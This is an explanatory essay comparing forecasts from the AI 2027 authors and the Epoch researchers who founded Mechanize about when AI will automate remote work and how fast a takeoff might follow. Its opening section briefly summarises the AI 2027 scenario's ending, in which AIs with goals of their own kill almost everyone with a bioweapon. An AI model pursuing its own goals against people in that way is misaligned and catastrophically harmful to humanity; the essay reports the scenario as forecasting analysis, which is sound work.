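# When will AI automate remote work? The disagreement between the AI 2027 authors and the Epoch researchers who founded Mechanize

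## Who disagrees about automating remote work, and about what exactly?

Remote work is fully automated when AI systems can do everything that people now do in jobs at a computer. This includes most office work but excludes physical work. In spring 2025, two small groups of forecasters both expected full automation to happen, but their dates for it, or for something close to it, were nearly two decades apart.

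One of them is the AI Futures Project. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a forecast of the coming years of AI in 2021. He set up the project to produce the sequel, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten. That sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on 3 April and tells a month-by-month story about an invented American company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo's co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who did the forecasts of computing power and security; and Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In the story, OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, its AIs take over the research that improves them, and by the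 end of the year they are better than any person at every task. In the hopeful ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. In the other, the race with China goes on, and in 2030 AIs with goals of their own use a bioweapon to kill almost everyone.

The other group came from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, and he and Ege Erdil were running it before they left. On 17 April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, they and their Epoch colleague Matthew Barnett announced a company. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives its aim as automating the whole economy "as soon as possible", and puts the market at the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. The announcement drew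 a lot of abuse online. Mechanize's product is narrower than its aim. It sells RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks with automatic grading, to AI laboratories for training their models, and it currently focuses on software engineering. The Decoder describes the goal of this work as a drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI that can take a remote employee's place without anyone redesigning the job around it.

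Each side has an interest in being believed. Mechanize's founders argue that AI models need more practice at ordinary work, and the company earns its money from laboratories that agree. The AI Futures Project wants people to take the dangers of fast AI progress seriously. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview, Lifland told Daniel Filan that a scenario reaches a wide audience and makes the matter feel more pressing than an abstract argument does. *AI 2027* also says that its goal was predictive accuracy and that it was not recommending anything. Jonas Vollmer, a member of the project's team, works at a venture firm that invested early in the AI company Anthropic. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both sides that April, is an investor in Mechanize and discloses it.

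In April 2025, Erdil told Patel that he expected a drop-in remote worker "around 2045". In *AI 2027*, superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, arrives around the end of 2027. The two sides also disagree about the order of events. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI to automate AI research first, speeding up its own improvement, and the rest of remote work soon afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu expect no great acceleration until AI has spread through much of the economy. Besiroglu told Patel that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". The two sides also disagree about whether to slow down. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* includes a slowdown, while the Mechanize founders want automation sooner.

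### Compute, software and practice

Both sides explain AI progress by the same few ingredients. One is compute, or computing power, which is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total used to make a model. *AI 2027* puts it at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much. Inference compute is what a finished model uses while it works, so forecasters usually count it per second. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, so the number of AI workers in the world depends on inference compute. Erdil's date of 2045 depends partly on how long it will take to build enough inference compute.

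Algorithmic progress, or software progress, means better methods, which get more ability from the same compute or the same ability from less. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of current AI progress to it. This matters to the dispute because an AI that does good research could in principle improve the software without waiting for new chips. If each improvement then made the next one come faster, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Erdil calls this a software-only singularity.

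In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely next time. In a Mechanize environment, the task might be to add a feature to an application or find a bug in it. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains its models in much the same way, on video games, coding challenges and research problems. But once OpenBrain has automated coding, in March 2027, its AIs can quickly produce training environments for the skills they still lack, so an AI company makes in-house what Mechanize sells.

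### Which milestone

People on the two sides have given dates for at least four different milestones, and several of their apparent contradictions disappear when forecasts are compared only for the same milestone.

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) asked when 99% of currently fully remote jobs would be automatable. Ajeya Cotra was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The question covers only jobs that were fully remote at the time, so new kinds of remote work would not delay the date. The 99% threshold means that a few jobs that are hard to automate would not delay it either.

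Erdil's answer to Patel used the stricter of two standards. Besiroglu had remarked that the date depends on whether a drop-in remote worker must do "literally everything" that can be done remotely or only most things, and Erdil said he meant literally everything. Under that standard, the date depends on when AI can do the hardest task. An AI could handle nearly every remote job years before it handles the last one, so a forecaster who had the earlier moment in mind could give a much earlier year while agreeing with Erdil about the technology.

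The AI Futures Project focuses mostly on a milestone for one occupation inside one company. In *AI 2027* this was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) has a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding in place of its coding staff. The test is whether the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both milestones cover much less than remote work. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, keeps its human engineers after the superhuman coder arrives because they still have skills that the AIs lack, such as research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

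The project's closest counterpart to full automation of remote work is a later stage, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is higher than Erdil's in quality, since most remote employees are not top experts, but slightly lower in coverage, since it requires "virtually all" tasks rather than "literally everything". The project calls its model's step from research skill to general ability very rough.

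Economic growth is a different kind of milestone, because AI can affect it only if firms buy and use the AI. Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, an Epoch podcast released on 28 March 2025 (Grilo, 2025). They began with the milestone of gross domestic product growing by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. An AI that could do every remote job would leave growth roughly unchanged if it stayed unreleased in one company's data center.

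This gap between what AI can do and what people use it for affects the whole debate. The dates in *AI 2027* are for when AI becomes able to do the work. OpenBrain decides not to release its Agent-2 model in January 2027 and keeps it for its own research, so the public cannot at first use the strongest AI in the story. On the podcast, Erdil specified that he meant jobs that AI "could" do. A month later, however, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) reached his figure of about 20 years partly by asking when the AI industry's revenue, which comes from customers paying for AI that they use, would match the wages of remote workers. His 2045 date therefore reflects deployment more than his answer to Patel suggests. Part of the difference between his date and those in *AI 2027* is probably the time that firms need to adopt a technology, though nobody has worked out how large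 a part.

Barnett put the ability needed for very rapid economic growth 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less, and growth above 30% a year about 20 years away or slightly more. The dates differ, without contradiction, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would push growth that high. At 75%, the chance of such growth reaches one half only when the chance of the ability reaches two thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.75), some years after the ability has become as likely as not.

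In calendar years, counting from 2025 where the speaker gave a number of years, the dates that people named that March and April look like this:

| Milestone | Able to, or used? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Able to, in one AI company | Early 2027 in the story of *AI 2027*; Lifland's own median 2030 |
| AI surpasses all people at all tasks | Able to | End of 2027 in the story of *AI 2027* |
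| Everything that can be done remotely | Able to | About 2045 (Erdil to Patel); about 2040 (Besiroglu to Patel) |
| Growth above 5% a year | Used | 2035–2040 (Barnett); about 2060 (Erdil) |
| Growth above 30% a year | Used | About 2045 or slightly later (Barnett) |

The year 2045 turns up twice, and Erdil and Barnett mean quite different things by it.

### A median and a story

Most of these dates are median forecasts, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. It could still happen years earlier or later. Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, but he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within 10.

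In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that the scenario's 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls later than the mode when a forecaster sees a good chance of an early arrival and a long tail of later possibilities. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, and spreads the remaining 55% over the decades after that, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is after 2029.

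The authors also had a practical reason for choosing 2027. Lifland told Filan that he began drafting in early 2024, when 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median. By publication that median had moved later, but shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and all of the authors still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

Lifland's forecast is therefore a fairer comparison with Erdil's 2045 than the scenario's 2027, which would put the disagreement at 18 years. The median Lifland stated at the time was 2030 for the superhuman coder, 15 years before Erdil's date. Because that milestone comes before the automation of all remote work, the gap between their forecasts for the same milestone is somewhat smaller, though still large enough to need explaining.

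### The range inside Epoch

Readers often took Erdil's dates for Epoch's, but he said that many others there had much shorter timelines. Barnett introduced him on the podcast as the most conservative forecaster on the staff, and thought he might be the most aggressive himself, with two colleagues close to him. Besiroglu's view was between theirs. When Patel pressed him, he suggested shortening Erdil's timeline by five years or 20%.

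Erdil's own estimate was not very firm either. On the podcast he said an AI able to do any remote job was maybe 30 years away, but by late April he was writing that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. The essay does not mention the earlier figure. Rough medians like these can probably shift by a decade depending on how the question is asked, so 2045 is only approximate.

The future founders of Mechanize did agree on where the value of AI would come from. In what Barnett called the standard Epoch view, AI will matter mainly because it does the ordinary work of the economy, such as organizing labor, making things and routine maintenance, and much less because of brilliant AI scientists. For that reason, he thought the popular image of a "country of geniuses in a data center" was misleading. This view is compatible with expecting the change in 10 years, as Barnett roughly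 did, or in 30.

Erdil and Barnett estimated that Erdil's timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's, and Barnett guessed that his own were about three times as long as those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Erdil recalled similar gaps in the 2023 dialogue, where Cotra's position was about the same as Barnett's was now, and Kokotajlo's about the same as Amodei's.

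## What did the two sides expect in 2023, and how have those expectations held up?

Kokotajlo and Erdil debated this question in late 2023, before Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* and Erdil co-founded Mechanize. They and Cotra wrote *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue moderated by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Each gave a median estimate of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's was 4 years away (late 2027), Cotra's 13 (late 2036) and Erdil's 40 (2063).

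Kokotajlo and Cotra reasoned from the same kind of model, which estimates how much training compute such an AI would need and when somebody will be able to pay for it. Better algorithms count as a reduction in the compute needed. The two disagreed about whether spending more on existing kinds of chips would be enough. In 2023 AI companies were still training models on sums that were small for them, and within a few years they could move up to training runs costing tens of billions of dollars. After that, growth would slow because it would require new data centers and chip factories. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would reach the milestone during the fast phase, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She pointed out that the difference between 25% and 50% amounts to one bit of evidence, which is very hard to argue about. Their medians were still nine years apart, because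 most of her remaining probability lay in the slow phase.

Erdil doubted the model itself, giving even odds that in 30 years he would think it had captured most of what mattered. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of it. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to this kind of AI, so he used the long timescales that suit a technology nobody has a concrete plan for. This can produce a median of 40 years. In an invented example, the model implies an 80% chance of such AI within 40 years, and the chance is only 20% if the model is wrong. Weighting the two equally gives 50%. Erdil also put a one-in-three chance on it taking more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance on more than 175.

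### Do delays multiply a forecast or add to it?

Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, which holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Erdil thought the same about Cotra's timetable. Cotra and Erdil treated the law as a multiplier, so something that looks 10 years away may well take 20. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years.

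His reason was that the law describes the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take because you imagine each step going well. He argued that extending a measured trend avoids this mistake. Nobody, he said, halves the slope of the steady improvement in computer chips to allow for delays. He did correct the part of his forecast that depended on imagined steps. He could easily picture success in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the gap and arrived at 2027. He left his slower scenarios unchanged because they relied on trends.

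The argument works for the trends themselves, but the trend in training compute doesn't show how much compute AI needs to hold a remote job. Forecasters have to judge that amount, and Kokotajlo's estimate was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's. Underestimating it would not be an example of the planning fallacy, but automation could still arrive many years later than forecast, especially once compute grows more slowly.

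Cotra was also cautious because, when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, nearly every doubt is a reason to expect longer. Erdil asked why the same reasoning did not apply to 20 years. Cotra answered that there are many more examples of big, society-wide changes happening over 20 years than over four.

### Long tasks, transfer and faster engineers

Kokotajlo's short timeline also required training to take fairly little compute. According to the horizon length hypothesis, a model needs more compute to learn a task when feedback takes longer to arrive. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. Kokotajlo recalled that Cotra's earlier forecast had put most of its weight on medium and long training examples, and even the medium ones averaged between 10⁴ and 10⁶ seconds of experience, or about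 three hours to twelve days. He thought that 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million tasks of a million seconds each, would probably be enough. If a short example stands for about one second, each part comes to 10¹⁴ seconds. Adding the long tasks therefore only doubles the total, while making every example a million seconds long would multiply it by a million. By the time of the dialogue, Cotra had largely accepted that short-task training plus tinkering was the default.

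Cotra remained doubtful about transfer learning, which means applying what one has learned to a very different situation, as people do when they run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah. She leaned toward thinking that AI would not get close to human ability at this within a decade, but she did not think it needed to. She thought a company could train a model directly on machine-learning engineering until it had an instinct for the work, as grizzly bears have an instinct for catching salmon. She expected the gaps in the model's abilities to make the process slower and more awkward than Kokotajlo supposed.

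Weak transfer was one of Erdil's main reasons for expecting that AI would not replace people throughout the economy. He expected the systems of 2033 to be very good at some things and to fail bizarrely at others. He mentioned reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe. Readers who tried it found that it followed the rules but missed winning moves.

Cotra proposed a test in which a model would be trained on many video games, each new to it, and then shown a type of game it had never seen, such as a first-person shooter. She asked Erdil whether he would change his mind if, by 2025, a model could play the unfamiliar game decently after about an hour of its own experience. Erdil said he would probably move substantially toward agreeing with her. Kokotajlo did not consider the test important to his own forecast, because he expected companies to automate AI research whether or not models passed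 it.

Earlier in the conversation, Habryka had asked how an AI engineer working ten times as fast would help if the supply of compute stayed the same. Kokotajlo, who was on an OpenAI team at the time, estimated that such an engineer would make his colleagues about ten times faster. He thought many easy improvements to the algorithms were left. Cotra agreed that there was more to find, but she thought the first AI that looked like an engineer would bring much less than a tenfold speedup, since people would need time to reorganize their work around it. Kokotajlo said that if he had believed human-level AI needed a model as large as the human brain, with around 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), he would have expected fast engineers to use up the easy improvements and then stall while they waited for bigger computers.

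### Six milestones and three sets of odds

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario. For every stage, the participants each gave the probability they would assign to artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2027 if events had reached that stage on schedule.

| Stage in Kokotajlo's scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
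| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4, able to operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Mid-2024: companies turn it into a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some new games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a coworker; researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
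| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the table, Erdil's odds rose more than 40-fold between stages 4 and 5, from about 0.43:1 to 19:1, while Kokotajlo's only doubled. Cotra, who had read stage 5 as covering research alone, was surprised and questioned Erdil. He explained that he had taken it to mean an AI that could do basically all the work of running an AI laboratory. If it could only do the research, he said, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. The later dispute over whether automating research quickly leads to automating everything else was therefore already present in how differently Cotra and Erdil read stage 5.

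In a 2026 comment under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months late, although models still could not learn continually from experience. By the table, Erdil should then have been near 30%. He replied that he was not, and that he must have imagined something more impressive in 2023. He put progress at the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected then, short of the 90th or higher that would have justified 30%. During the dialogue he had warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to settle later whether they had happened, and he was right. The exercise shows how the three of them reasoned, but it cannot settle whose forecasts were better.

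Another commenter in the thread suggested that the scenario fits if every gap is stretched by a factor of 1.7, with stage 2 arriving in the second quarter of 2025 and stage 3 in the fourth. Both dates are nine months later than in the scenario, so a constant delay fits at least as well as a multiplier. This is mild support for Kokotajlo's way of allowing for surprises, but there are only two data points, and both dates are matters of opinion.

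### Erdil's median world

Erdil also described the future he considered typical, though he cautioned that it did not cover everything he found plausible. He thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in five years, by late 2028. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score in July 2025, less than two years after his forecast.

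Erdil also expected that in ten years single AI laboratories might be earning around $30 billion a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher reviewing the dialogue in early 2025, noted that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that revenue at AI companies was tripling each year, which pointed to about $30 billion in 2026. Revenue has grown even faster than that. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Five months at that rate would bring in $27 billion, so Anthropic will almost certainly pass $30 billion for 2026 as a whole, about three years after Erdil's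 forecast rather than ten.

He forecast that the largest training runs would use 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in 5 to 10 years, or roughly 500 to 50,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The forecast cannot be checked yet, because the period begins in late 2028 and AI companies rarely disclose the size of their runs. To reach the lower figure by late 2028, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

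Erdil also did not expect AI to be able to replace people in most or all of the economy's tasks, even after a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. He thought the AI industry in 2033 would look like the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not economically transformative. He added that even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take a few years, and perhaps a decade, to have their full effect, because people would be slow to use them. None of these predictions has failed so far. Anthropic's reported revenue run rate is about 0.1% of the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. But these are predictions for 2033, and they could still fail before then.

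The predictions that can be checked so far were about capability and revenue, and Erdil underestimated the pace of both. He acknowledged this in 2025 but cut his median only from 40 years to 30, rather than by half or two-thirds, because he thought progress on keeping track of long tasks and acting independently was about what he had expected. By April 2025 he was giving Patel a date of 2045. In 2026 he said his forecasts had been consistently too pessimistic because he had been hedging against the possibility that scaling would hit a bottleneck. This hedge also accounts for much of his 40-year median, so the absence of a bottleneck so far should count against the long forecast too. It does not refute that forecast, because a bottleneck could still appear between winning mathematics medals and holding a job.

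Cotra's 2025 review adds some evidence for Erdil's view. AI agents had improved on tests of few-hour programming tasks almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had expected products that could book flights and shop for her to come first, and none worked well enough for her to use. If those products had arrived too, she wrote, her timeline would have matched Kokotajlo's.

### Kokotajlo's late 2027

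Kokotajlo's median date is about a year away. Missing it would not by itself show that he was badly calibrated, since a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date. He has also said that the six-stage scenario was a thought experiment, and that his real forecast was similar but took one to two years longer. That would put AI doing nearly all the research at its own company between early 2027 and early 2028.

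Evidence from 2026 suggests that Kokotajlo's late-2027 date for automating 99% of remote jobs is too early. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, gives his median estimate of how much AI speeds up coding as 2 times. In his scenario, researchers and engineers at AI companies had already doubled their productivity by mid-2025, and not only in coding. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still discussed AI systems capable of fully building their successors as a future possibility. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from around 15%. If that estimate is about right, and automating 99% of remote jobs is at least as hard as automating AI research, then it is unlikely to happen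 by late 2027.

Kokotajlo looks much stronger on a narrower bet he and Erdil worked out over dinner, in which each promised to move toward the other's view if he lost. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher and does not write code, predicted that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of his machine-learning experiments, while he designed them and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this would probably take more than fifteen years. Redwood Research's title describes AI already doing very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. Kokotajlo's experiments would be smaller, though possibly harder to check, and he will probably win.

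Which side was closer on remote work as a whole depends partly on whether one measures the error as a ratio or in years. As a ratio, the 4-year and 40-year forecasts are equally wrong if the true answer is about 12.6 years, or mid-2036. In years, they are equally wrong if the true date is late 2045. Kokotajlo also said in advance what would prove him wrong. He will not blame government restrictions for the delay if the largest training runs in 2030 are several factors of ten bigger than in 2023, the systems are of the same general kind, and AGI still has not arrived.

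## How do the AI 2027 authors get from automated coding to superintelligence so quickly?

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows in December. Two supplements give the reasoning for these dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the length of the takeoff, the period between that arrival and superintelligence.

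The AI 2027 authors expect a software intelligence explosion, a loop that in their version starts with coding. They think that once AI does all the coding at an AI company, faster research will soon produce an AI that is also good at deciding what to research.

### When AI takes over the coding

Lifland and Jurkovic count an AI as a superhuman coder only if the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

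Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, and Lifland thought it would need ten years of work. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes a little over 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take about six years and end in 2031.

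Two assumptions bring Lifland's date forward. The first is that growth may be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, which cuts the six years to about three. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, the same as a constant doubling time. The second assumption is that AI speeds up AI research well before it can do all of the coding. The AI Futures Project later reported that with both assumptions and Lifland's median values for everything else, the model's date for a superhuman coder was January 2027. With only the second assumption, it was September 2028.

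The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of short AI research tasks. It then adds time for what those tasks leave out, such as large codebases, vague instructions and low running costs. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch add up to about 75 months. Lifland's median date by this method was December 2028. He then moved his overall forecast to 2030 to allow for things neither model covered.

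### How much faster research goes

Kokotajlo and Lifland take the superhuman coder of March 2027 as given and assume that the company gets no more chips. They measure AI's effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means one week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as five weeks without it.

They divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expect AI to take over the second first, because examples of code are plentiful and checking code is easier than judging a research idea. They guess that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast as the company's staff, yet speed up research as a whole only about 5 times, since experiments would still take time to run and people would still choose them. The 5 comes from multiplying several rough ranges:

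- The company can put all its compute behind its best project for a while (1.5 to 3 times).
- It can run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It wastes less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2 times).
- It can run more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Together these give about 5.8, which the authors rounded down to 5 and called a guess.

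The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing experiments. Its multiplier is 25. If everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their normal speed, and they extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. This reduces the 30-fold speedup to about 7-fold. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8-fold, but the error is small compared with the other uncertainties.) They then multiplied by 3 for the extra copies, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and by about a half for the lack of variety among copies, which gave 26.

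A separate estimate, based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, came to 24. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Another estimate, which extended the list of ranges above, came to 417, and the authors set it aside as too high.

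Beyond this point, the multiplier grows through better research taste. In the same small survey, the median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the taste of its best one would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland place the next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, above the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researchers. They count each gap as a 3.25-fold speedup, so two gaps multiply progress by about 10, raising the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence they multiply by another 8, reaching 2,000. These estimates assume that taste can improve beyond the best human by more than the gap the survey found between median and best researchers.

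### Turning 118 years into ten months

Kokotajlo and Lifland then ask how long the company's human researchers would need for each step if they had the same chips and no help from AI.

| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone: median (80% interval) | Simulated time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
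| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | | |

At a constant multiplier of 5, the four years in the top row would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. But the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way. If it rises by the same percentage with each unit of research completed, the time needed is

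T = (Y ÷ m₁) × (1 − m₁ ÷ m₂) ÷ ln(m₂ ÷ m₁),

where Y is the number of human-only years and m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the step. For the first step this is 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 1.61, or about 0.4 years. Five months is also the gap in the story, from March to August. The simulated figure is a little shorter, partly because some runs have no gap at all. The same formula gives 0.3 and 0.16 years for the later steps, so 118 years of human research fit into a little over ten months.

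The human-only years are even less certain than the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 19 years by assuming that it had taken 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that 5 more would produce one as good as its best. That would increase the total by half, from 10 to 15. They define the next step as twice as large as the gap between the median and best researcher, so the total must grow by half two more times, to about 34, which adds 19 years. If reaching the level of the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the next step would take 60 human-only years instead of 19, and about eleven months of calendar time instead of three and a half.

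Errors of this kind matter less late in the takeoff. If the last step needed 950 years of human research instead of 95, the formula would still give under two years. The short takeoff therefore depends mainly on the multipliers and on the research not stalling. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for a stall. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The FutureSearch forecasters expected the first two steps together to take about a year and a half, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's seven months.

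The forecast also applies only if coding is automated early. Lifland told Filan that if this happens within a year or so, it must have taken fairly little compute and algorithmic progress, and the remaining steps would probably take little as well. A superhuman coder in 2035 would be weaker evidence of a fast takeoff.

### Why the rest of the economy can wait

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of compute, from those that slow the use of AI in the economy, such as regulation or the time it takes to build factories. Someone who takes both seriously will expect a takeoff lasting decades, in which AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the proceeds to improve a little more. *AI 2027* disputes the bottlenecks on AI progress, arguing that better researchers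 get more out of the same compute.

If that is right, the loop can run on code, experiments and chips that the company already has, without robots, new factories or customers. This is why Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software and leave out better chip designs, which have to go through a factory first. Erdil and Barnett had objected that AI research requires such a broad range of abilities that AI might master it only after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed about the range, but they expected companies to automate research early anyway, because it is the work companies have the strongest reason to automate, they have plenty of data on it, and it involves no physical work.

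Kokotajlo and Lifland consider other remote work only in the last step, to superintelligence. They estimate that the move from AI research to everything else is about half the size of the jump from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, because they expect many of the skills to transfer. They offer no measurement of this, although their forecast of when AI could do the work of accountants, lawyers and managers depends on it.

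### What they say about compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research needs compute for experiments, but they dispute how tightly this limits its speed. Because of this limit, they estimate that a 100-fold speedup in coding would speed up research only fivefold.

One objection relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If AI cannot speed up something that takes 10% of researchers' time, the argument goes, research can never go more than 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if the researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that couldn't help carry out experiments but chose ones that were three times as informative would still triple the rate of progress.

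This is a good answer to a fixed cap, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on research taste. The evidence that taste can keep improving on a fixed supply of compute is the survey of eight friends, the high pay of top researchers, and the continued improvement of models trained with the same amount of compute. High pay shows that companies value the difference between good and excellent researchers, but an AI 250 times as productive is far outside that range. How tightly compute limits research is a separate question, covered later.

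### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, arguing that it lacked a strong conceptual basis and had little support from data. The authors replied late that year in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

One of titotal's objections was that the superexponential version more or less assumes the explosion it forecasts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, which is December 2028 counting from March 2025. The date is the same whether AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

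Lifland replied that the starting horizon can't be lowered without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI would also be doubling more slowly, so lowering the starting point should shift the whole curve to a later date. He also defended superexponential (faster than exponential) growth. By METR's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of progress leads to such an AI, growth has to become superexponential at some point. Lifland said he should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

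His reply deals with the nanoseconds but not with when the curve starts to bend. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in late 2032. Lifland told Filan that he had chosen the 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable, and the original model treated it as certain. He later estimated the difficulty of longer and longer tasks without looking at what his answers implied. He concluded that the strong acceleration would probably begin at tasks of weeks to months, so the original curve probably bent too early.

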